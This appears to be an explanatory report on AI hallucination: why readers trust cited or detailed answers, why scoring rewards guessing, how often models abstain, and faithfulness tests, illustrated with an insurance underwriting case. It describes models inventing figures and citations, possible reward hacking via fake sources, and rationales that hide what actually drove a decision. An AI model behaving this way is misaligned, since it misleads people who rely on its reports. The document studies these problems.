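In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some participants saw no references, while others saw references that were valid in some cases and invented or broken in others. On average, references raised trust whether or not they were valid, though the effect was significant for only three of the nine search topics. Participants trusted the same text less when they were told that AI had produced it than when it appeared as an ordinary search result.

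Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that readers pay some attention to what a citation contains. Their 303 participants typed in their own questions and rated the answers, which came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The random links may have been easier to notice than the invalid references in Li and Aral's study, because they were often about an unrelated subject.

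More recent work supports the basic finding about explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a source document. Those who also had an explanation written by a language model accepted more answers and trusted the AI more than those who had only the document. They trusted the explanation no more than the document, so they may not have noticed its influence.

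A much smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Confidence again grew much more than accuracy, although predicting a model's behavior is a different task from judging whether its claims are true.

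Style does not always matter. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. Some citations also help readers tell correct claims from incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), each citation opened a window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. In the preregistered experiment described above, people also relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a similar benefit in earlier work may have come from the credibility of the sources, which the researchers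 had vetted.

These findings are compatible with the results on invalid references if a citation has two separate effects. Its presence makes an answer look supported, and the cited text, if the reader sees it, can reveal that the answer is wrong. A bracketed number after the Maple Street floor area would have only the first effect. If the answer also had to show the supporting line of the application beside the claim, the underwriter would see that no such line exists.

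*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read text generated by a model. Their brains responded differently to hallucinated words only when they recognized the hallucination. The paper suggests that fluent, plausible text weakens the mind's detection of conflict. The sample was small and the setting was a laboratory, but the result doesn't support the hope that readers will sense something is wrong when they fail to spot an error.

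### Why specific detail misleads

A shop owner who gives the grocery area as 3,217 square feet has probably measured it or read it off a plan. Someone without a source would more likely say "about three thousand" or "I'm not sure". Inventing an exact figure is risky for a person, who may be asked where it came from, has to keep the rest of the story consistent with it, and can face legal consequences for a false statement on an insurance application.

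A model can write a precise number in about as many tokens as a vague phrase, and the rest of the answer will tend to agree with that number. The model does not need a source to write 3,217 instead of 3,200, even though 3,217 looks more like a measurement.

Suppose, for illustration, that people who know a shop's area state an exact figure 80 percent of the time, and people who don't know it do so 10 percent of the time. By the formula above, an exact figure multiplies the odds that the speaker has a source by 8, so a listener who started with a 50 percent chance of a source should move to about 89 percent. Suppose also that a model states an exact figure 90 percent of the time when the area is in its input and 80 percent of the time when it is not. The factor is then about 1.1, and a reader who started at 50 percent should move only to about 53 percent. A reader who treated the model like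 a person would be far too confident, putting the chance at about 89 percent.

The size of the factor depends on how often a model gives a definite answer without evidence. Bronder's test with missing table values showed that models differ widely in this. An exact figure from a model that reliably declines to guess would be good evidence of a source. But the reader would have to know the model's record, because a figure from a model that guesses looks the same.

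Experience with search systems may strengthen the habit of trusting detail. Miroyan and colleagues observed that answers based on web search typically contain precise data, dates and names, and that users preferred them for looking up facts. But Mohsin and colleagues expect models to make errors particularly on specific dates, numerical constants and rare attributes, because these have no pattern to compress. So when a model answers from memory, the details that look most like evidence of a source are among those it is most likely to get wrong.

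A precise claim is easier to test, though. An owner can confirm or correct "3,200 square feet" more easily than "a modest grocery section". In ordinary conversation, detail is credible partly because someone could correct it. But that possibility doesn't make the Maple Street acceptance more reliable unless someone asks the owner.

### Expertise, hedging and stated confidence

Most people in these experiments were not specialists, and an experienced underwriter would notice errors they would miss. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

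There is moderate evidence that knowledge helps. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged whether news items were real and whether a person or a machine had written them. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate, with correlations of 0.29 for whether an item was real and 0.35 for who wrote it. Familiarity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in accuracy. People also improved over their first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 they became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake". *Can Humans Tell?* attributes this to fatigue. An underwriter reviewing a long queue of applications may have the same difficulty.

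General education has mixed effects. Li and Aral found that references raised trust less among people with a college degree and among those who had worked in technology. But both groups trusted AI search results more to begin with.

Expertise should substantially reduce the problem for claims about general rules. An underwriter who knows the guidebook would catch an answer that put the limit at 8,000 square feet. Expertise helps much less with invented facts about the applicant, because an underwriter can't know from experience how large an unseen shop is. An experienced underwriter could spot an absurd figure, such as 90,000 square feet for a neighborhood grocery, but 3,200 is in the range an expert would expect, which may make it more convincing.

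Readers respond to hedges, as the experiment with different levels of certainty showed. Even if current models hedge more than GPT-3.5 did, their hedges are a useful signal only if they appear more often when the model is wrong or lacks evidence than when it is right.

Recent measurements suggest that a model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time. That gap is fairly small, but it widened on harder questions, where accuracy fell more than stated confidence did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports a worse result on one narrow task. For five of six current models, stated confidence either gave no information about whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was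 wrong. The models differed consistently in their average confidence, so a reader who saw "90 percent sure" learned more about which model had written the answer than about whether it was correct.

Developers can make an answer's wording reflect the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that chose "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" according to the probability the model assigned to its answer. Readers' estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct became better calibrated, and readers got better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. This result is probably the strongest reason to think the problem is partly fixable. But readers' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, and the wording could be only as reliable as the model's probabilities, which were often wrong.

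Other ways of displaying uncertainty have had less selective effects. When Li and Aral highlighted text by the model's confidence, trust fell even among participants who saw high-confidence passages in green as well as uncertain ones in orange. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person trial comparing a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only implied their conclusion. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to help people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

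Even perfectly calibrated wording would show how likely an answer is to be true, not whether the evidence set supports it. Hedging is more useful when it names the missing fact. An underwriter can learn what to ask the owner from "The application does not state the grocery area, which may be about 3,200 square feet," but not from "We are fairly confident that Maple Street Market qualifies."

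## Why a model answers when it has no evidence

The way a model generates text allows it to write that the application does not state the grocery area, but models often invent an answer instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave a wrong answer rather than declining. ChatGPT's main suggestion was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

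Telling a model to answer only when it knows doesn't reliably stop it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Four researchers, three of them from OpenAI, give two reasons why a model answers without evidence. Learning to predict text leads a model to make some errors, even if the text contains none. Later training could remove many of these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

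### From judging statements to producing them

The first part of the explanation connects two tasks: producing valid responses, and judging whether a given response is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities separate valid responses from errors poorly will also produce errors. The proof starts from this setup:

1. Divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of responses in each set. "I don't know" belongs to V.
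2. Assume that the training text contains only valid responses. After training, the model gives each response some probability of being its output. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to responses in E.
3. Build a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors drawn at random from E.
4. Use the model as a judge. If it gives a response a probability above 1/|E|, label the response valid. Otherwise, label it an error. The share of wrong labels is errᵢᵢᵥ, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

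The result is

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all responses above the cutoff of 1/|E| and those responses' share of the training text. It measures how far the model departs from the text it learned from.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can be wrong. One is to label an error valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces an error mislabeled this way with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test.

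The judge may also reject a valid response because the model gives it a low probability. Suppose such responses make up 30 percent of the training text, and so 15 percent of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30 percent of its probability on responses below the cutoff. Only a little of that, at most |V|/|E|, can be on valid responses, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors.

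When the model answers questions, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question, divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005. If the judge mislabeled 20 percent of the test and δ were 0.01, the model would make errors at least 38 percent of the time.

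How well a model can judge whether an answer is correct depends on the subject. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern connects a stranger's name to a birthday. A model can also make errors because it is poorly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found the one D.

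### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound for facts without a pattern. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a fifth of the entries in a large sample appear exactly once, the next entry has roughly a one-in-five chance of being new.

In their simplified setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99 percent probability,

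err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once in the training data and δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent with a million training examples and about 18 percent with 100 million. The usual summary, that the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, is therefore only approximate. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model gets close to the formula's minimum, so for large N the bound can't be made much stronger.

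Singletons help estimate how many facts the training data never included. They need not be the facts that the model gets wrong, since it may have memorized them. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

### What the bound assumes about abstention

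A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound accounts for this through δ. Suppose 90 percent of the training examples about birthdays give the date and 10 percent say "I don't know". When the model that always abstains is used as a judge, it rejects every correct date, so it mislabels 45 percent of the test and 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.9. But δ is also 0.9, because the model says "I don't know" 100 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in the training examples. The right-hand side of the bound is then slightly below zero, so the bound requires no errors.

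A model can therefore avoid the bound by abstaining more often than its training text does. Next-token training works against this, because if the model gave the responses above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Training should therefore keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, which is different from stating confidence accurately in words. They reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

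The bound thus applies mainly to models that have had only the first round of training. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, since the theorem already allows for them. Some of the other assumptions are optimistic, because real training text contains errors and its questions differ from those that users later ask. The researchers expect both problems to raise the error rate.

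### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but developers then have to decide whether the result is an improvement. Most judge this with benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so even a poor guess has a higher expected score than abstaining if it has any chance of being right.

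The alternative is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × L. This is above zero only when p is greater than a threshold t, and the penalty that produces a given threshold is

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3.) At 60 percent confidence, a model's expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering and 0 for abstaining.

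| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60 percent sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues also propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each question. Without it, a model can't distinguish an exam that rewards guesses from a question where a mistake would harm the person asking. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous.

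The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" would probably score a 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, and a fair reply with some factual errors would score a 5 or 6. Searching for documents does not change the incentive, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

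The review shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from that reward. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that benchmark scores guide developers' choices of data, methods and models. They also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Most leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining during that time, so other influences must matter too.

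### Applying both arguments to Maple Street Market

The size of Maple Street Market's grocery area was never available to the model, unlike a rare fact that appeared once in its training data but wasn't retained. A larger model would not have it either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that some real-world questions are unanswerable whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason.

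The statistical argument applies to part of this case. A model can't work out the exact area of an unseen shop from patterns, and many wrong figures are plausible. If it fills in a number because such sentences usually contain one, that number will nearly always be wrong.

The singleton rate, however, is of little use here because it estimates how often the model will lack a fact when the questions resemble those in its training data. With applications from small shops, the model might lack almost every fact that the applicants left out. The bound also describes a model before post-training, and an insurer would use a post-trained one.

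The theory also tests whether an answer is true, not whether it is grounded, so an invented figure that happened to be right would count as valid. It gives each question a single correct answer, but two shops with identical applications could need different decisions, as in Bronder's test with missing table values. Kalai and colleagues call this "latent context" and leave it outside their definition of an error.

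The scoring argument fits the case better, since it requires only that the model is unsure. Suppose 60 percent of similar shops are below the 5,000-square-foot limit, and the model gives this shop the same probability of being below it. If a test gives one point for a correct acceptance or rejection and nothing for a wrong decision or a referral, accepting scores 0.6 on average and referring scores 0. If a wrong decision instead loses 3 points, accepting scores −0.6 on average, so the model should refer the application.

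But suppose 90 percent of similar shops are below the limit. Accepting then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the rule favors accepting a shop that nobody has measured. A high threshold makes a model answer only when it is probably right, but it can be probably right about a shop without evidence about that shop. For an insurer that must base its decision on the applicant's own facts, an instruction to refer any application that doesn't state the grocery area would be safer than a confidence threshold.

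The exact figure has a lower expected score than the decision. If 3,200 had a 5 percent chance of being right to the nearest hundred, the expected score for stating it would be 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8. A model that followed the rule might accept the shop but leave out the figure, and the underwriter could then see that the decision was not based on a measurement.

The proof that guessing scores best also assumes that abstaining always scores zero. In Richardson and colleagues' underwriting test, referral can earn full marks because it is the correct decision when the decisive fact is missing. An insurer can score its own system the same way, but the developer may have trained and selected the underlying model using tests that reward guessing.

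### How a model registers that it knows something

Developers do train models to decline some questions, and interpretability research has begun to explain how this works inside the network. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features that respond to familiar people and subjects can switch them off. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the default, and the model answers "basketball". When a user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stays on and the model declines. But when the same model was given only the start of a sentence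 about Batkin's sport, outside the chat format, it continued with "pickleball".

The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model stopped declining to answer and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model's answers sometimes expressed doubt.

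This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a subject but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known subjects were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Familiarity with the name had allowed the model to answer, and it then gave a likely paper.

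The evidence comes from a few examples in one model. Turning on the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many of the experiments also had to push features far beyond their normal activity. The researchers therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

If other models work in a similar way, Maple Street Market could be a difficult case. Its application covers many familiar subjects, such as groceries, cafes and mixed-use buildings, and the guidebook gives a clear rule about floor area. These might suppress a model's default of declining to answer, even though the one fact that matters is missing. No experiment described here tests that possibility.

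### How often models abstain

Measurements from 2026 show large differences between models. In February, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of the time the 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They published each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 per error. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. Subtracting the right and wrong answers from the total gives the abstentions.

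They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. All figures in the table are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Abstained with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
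| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the safeguard, when Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 97 percent of the time instead of abstaining. The figure was about 92 percent for Grok 4, 86 percent for GPT-5 and 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude came last on accuracy but second under scoring that deducted a point for each error. The researchers used default settings and did not equalize costs, so they caution against treating this as a controlled comparison. Newer models have since replaced all four.

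Figures for somewhat later models also vary widely. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. These are probably shares of the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57 percent of all questions correctly, and the two figures add up to more than 100 percent. On that reading, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37 percent of all questions and abstained on about 6 percent. The site is a secondary source, so its numbers are only a rough guide.

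Both benchmarks test whether a model can identify questions it can't answer from memory. Handling an application with a blank field requires it to detect that information is missing from a document. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other.

### Whether different scoring has helped

Developers who look only at accuracy might reject a method that reduces hallucination. The safeguard in the table cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent of questions, but accuracy also fell, from 49 to 42 percent.

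When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the safeguard raised it to 0.30. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and then to 0.26. With no penalty, the researchers told the models never to abstain and had them choose the better of their two answers, which slightly increased accuracy.

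Two smaller OpenAI models show how much abstention depends on instructions. On the ordinary questions, o4-mini was right 20.6 percent of the time and wrong 76.8 percent, while GPT-5-mini was right 16.0 percent and wrong 20.8 percent. GPT-5-mini declined most of the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the added answers was right, so abstaining had mostly prevented errors.

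The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

These experiments show that a different scoring rule can make a cautious system look better, and that models respond somewhat to the rule. Nobody retrained a model under the new rule, so the results don't establish that changing the benchmarks would reduce hallucination in later models. Developers appear to be starting to count errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of a "net score", which subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

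The researchers acknowledge that open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. An insurer could specify this in its system message, but the scores at the higher penalties suggest that the insurer should test whether the model follows the instruction.

The safeguard can fail when evidence is missing. If a model gave Maple Street Market's area as 3,200 square feet in one answer and 4,100 in the other, the difference could reveal that it was guessing. But both answers would accept the shop, so a check that compared only the decisions would miss the difference.

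### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin and colleagues argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Their main proof uses diagonalization. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

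They also claim that every model is wrong infinitely often, but the printed proof contains a slip. It chooses the model for question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model is chosen only once. Choosing models in an order that repeats each one infinitely often would repair the proof.

Even when repaired, the argument matters little in practice. It shows that there could be a truth every model would fail to match, but it doesn't show that facts about shops or birthdays are like that, or how often a model would get them wrong. It also counts any mismatch with the defined truth as a hallucination, so an abstention could count as one.

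Mohsin and colleagues base a second argument on the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, so any model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. The theorem doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, though Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal and treat it as a sign of incompleteness. A third argument, that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, is true, but a model can decline to answer questions about facts it has not stored.

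Kalai and colleagues use a simple example to show that hallucination is not strictly inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate if the database was correct, but it would be far less useful than a chatbot. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses.

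The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A system that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong, but it can avoid errors if it is allowed to abstain. Mohsin and colleagues also agree that benchmarks encourage confident fabrication. Karpowicz also describes a result by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. That would not help a model answer correctly about Maple Street Market's floor area unless the data included it.

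Karpowicz's own impossibility theorem applies when parts of a model compete over the same fact. It shows that no method of combining what the parts have learned can meet four goals at once: reporting that knowledge truthfully, expressing no more confidence than the parts justify, using every relevant part, and giving the best answer the knowledge allows. The resulting answer may still be true, as with his "lucky hallucinations".

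Karpowicz illustrates the choice with a question about trade talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not about how they ended. It could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15 percent, or claim to have no information at all. It could also describe the talks and state that it has no information about the outcome, which he considers truthful but possibly unsatisfying to the user. The Maple Street referral is an answer of this last kind, and the underwriter has to wait for the owner's reply before deciding.

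## Invented reasons and what they do not show

The reasons a model states for its answer can have two faults. They may cite facts or sources that do not exist, or real facts that played no part in reaching the answer. An underwriter can find the first fault by checking the file, but not the second, because the real facts will be there.

A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it states what actually led the model to its answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write reasons, not that those reasons led to its decision. The ability to write reasons is still useful, for example for summarizing a pattern or suggesting hypotheses.

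### Four acceptances of Maple Street Market

Suppose a broker added a note to the shop's application saying "Good client, please approve." The guidebook gives such notes no weight, but the note is part of the model's input and could influence the answer. In each of these made-up cases, the model accepts the shop and gives the same reason, that the grocery area is below 5,000 square feet.

| | What the file contains | Area the model states | What led to the acceptance |
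|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, faithful rationale | No grocery area | About 3,200 | The invented figure |
| Real facts, unfaithful rationale | A floor area of 8,000, one third of it groceries, and the broker's note | About 2,667 | The broker's note |
| Both faults | No grocery area, and the broker's note | About 3,200 | The broker's note |
| Neither fault, but a wrong decision | A floor area of 8,000, one third of it groceries, and a deep fryer that the guidebook excludes | About 2,667 | The area |

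A model computes each token from the text before it, including text it wrote itself, so a figure it invents can lead to a decision. When that happens, the rationale accurately describes how the model reached the decision, even though nothing supports the decision.

An unfaithful rationale is hardest to notice when the facts it cites are real. Here the area, the rule and the decision are all correct. But if another shop has 6,000 square feet of groceries and a note from the same broker, the model may accept it too and state a different reason.

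An insurer can test for this by changing one thing in the application and running it again. Keeping the note and raising the area to 6,000 square feet is more informative than removing the note, because without the note the model might accept the shop based on its area, and the decision would look the same as before. If the model still accepts the shop at 6,000 square feet, the area did not decide the case.

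The case with neither fault would pass both checks, because every stated fact is in the file and the area did lead to the acceptance. The acceptance is still a mistake, because the search never returned the page that excludes deep fryers. A better search or an underwriter who knows the guidebook might catch it.

### Sources that do not exist

An invented figure looks more reliable with a source beside it. The acceptance might attribute the 3,200 square feet to a county property record that the system never searched. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied when models make up such references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks sourced.

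Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medical research, divided equally among three cells:

- Known-real: the question concerns a well-known work.
- Obscure-but-real: the work exists, but few others have cited it.
- Unanswerable: no such work exists, so any citation offered for it is fake.

The study began with 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. They came from three series of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each series had a base checkpoint, trained only to predict text, and three from later stages of post-training.

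Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts: the question alone, the question with a request for at least two academic citations, the question with a request for a long answer but no mention of sources, and the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Software checked the citations against databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search examined those the software could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake.

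| Estimated share of answers with a fake citation | Plain question | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes, 39.5 and −8.3 points, differ by 47.8 points. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, which reduced the difference to 41.5 points. The rise among post-trained checkpoints stayed almost the same, at 39.8 points.

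The low rates of fake citations for base checkpoints do not show that they were careful, because a checkpoint can also score low by rarely citing anything. The base version of OLMo 2 13B gave a citation in only 5.3 percent of its answers, compared with 76.3 percent for the final version. Qwen2.5-72B, the only base checkpoint among the three added later, cited heavily, and its share of answers with a fake citation rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent when the prompt asked for sources.

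Length explains only part of the effect. Among the post-trained checkpoints, about 45 percent of answers contained a fake citation when the models were asked for a long answer, compared with 74 percent when they were asked for citations. Asking for sources therefore seems to be a poor safeguard when a model cannot look them up. Giving permission to be uncertain reduced the share of answers that cited anything from 67.7 percent with the plain question to 31.9 percent.

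Post-training had a large effect of its own. On obscure-but-real questions, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation rose from 4.8 percent for base checkpoints to 56.7 percent for the final ones. With all 15 checkpoints included, it rose from 8.1 to 44.8 percent. Most of the increase was already present after instruction tuning, so preference tuning is unlikely to be the main cause in these models, even if it rewards answers that look supported.

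Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure-but-real questions, where a correct citation exists but a model is unlikely to remember it. But fabrication rose broadly across the three groups of questions, and with 15 checkpoints the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction. Using 15 checkpoints instead of the original 12 raised the study's chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size from 73 to 83 percent.

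In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether their format was correct, to see what an evaluator who never checks citations would prefer. On a series not used in training, the preference model ranked the post-trained answer above the base answer in 86 percent of pairs. That fell to 52 percent among pairs with equal numbers of citations, so its rankings depended mostly on the number of citations. People may do something similar, since voters in *Search Arena* favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

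Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions more readily, so when asked for sources they cannot look up, they may invent some even if training never rewarded fake ones. To test whether invented sources come from this readiness to comply or from the reward, someone would have to change the reward during training.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who also hand-labeled all the citations used to validate the automated judge. In a check of 150 citations, the automated process found 78 percent of the fake ones. The judge's verdicts also shifted toward "fabricated" partway through the work. The differences between prompts are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates, though the size of those differences is also uncertain. The 47.8-point difference was 33.5 points under the analysis exactly as registered, but that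 analysis relied on a database check that later proved unreliable.

The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters and answered without retrieval, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. The results also leave out citations to real works that do not support the claims they are cited for, because the judge never used that category.

For an insurer, a source that does not exist is the easier fault to catch. Software can compare each cited document with a log of what the system received or fetched. If an answer cites a county property record that is not in the log, the software can reject the citation before an underwriter reads it.

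### The paired-question test

Testing whether a rationale is faithful requires evidence about the answer from somewhere other than the rationale. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, get this evidence by asking a question in both directions. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Their test has three steps:

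1. Write a pair of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so that the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other.
2. Collect ten responses to each question, with step-by-step reasoning.
3. Flag the pair if the model is much more accurate on one question than on the other, by at least 50 percentage points, and a general lean toward yes or no can account for the errors. The lean must be at least 5 points away from an even split on questions of that type.

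In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and its explanation in the published response was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. By that reasoning, Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The explanation in that published response was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible on its own, but the first relies on a comparison that is meaningless according to the second.

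The researchers tested 15 post-trained models and one base model on 4,834 pairs. These are some of the results:

| | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
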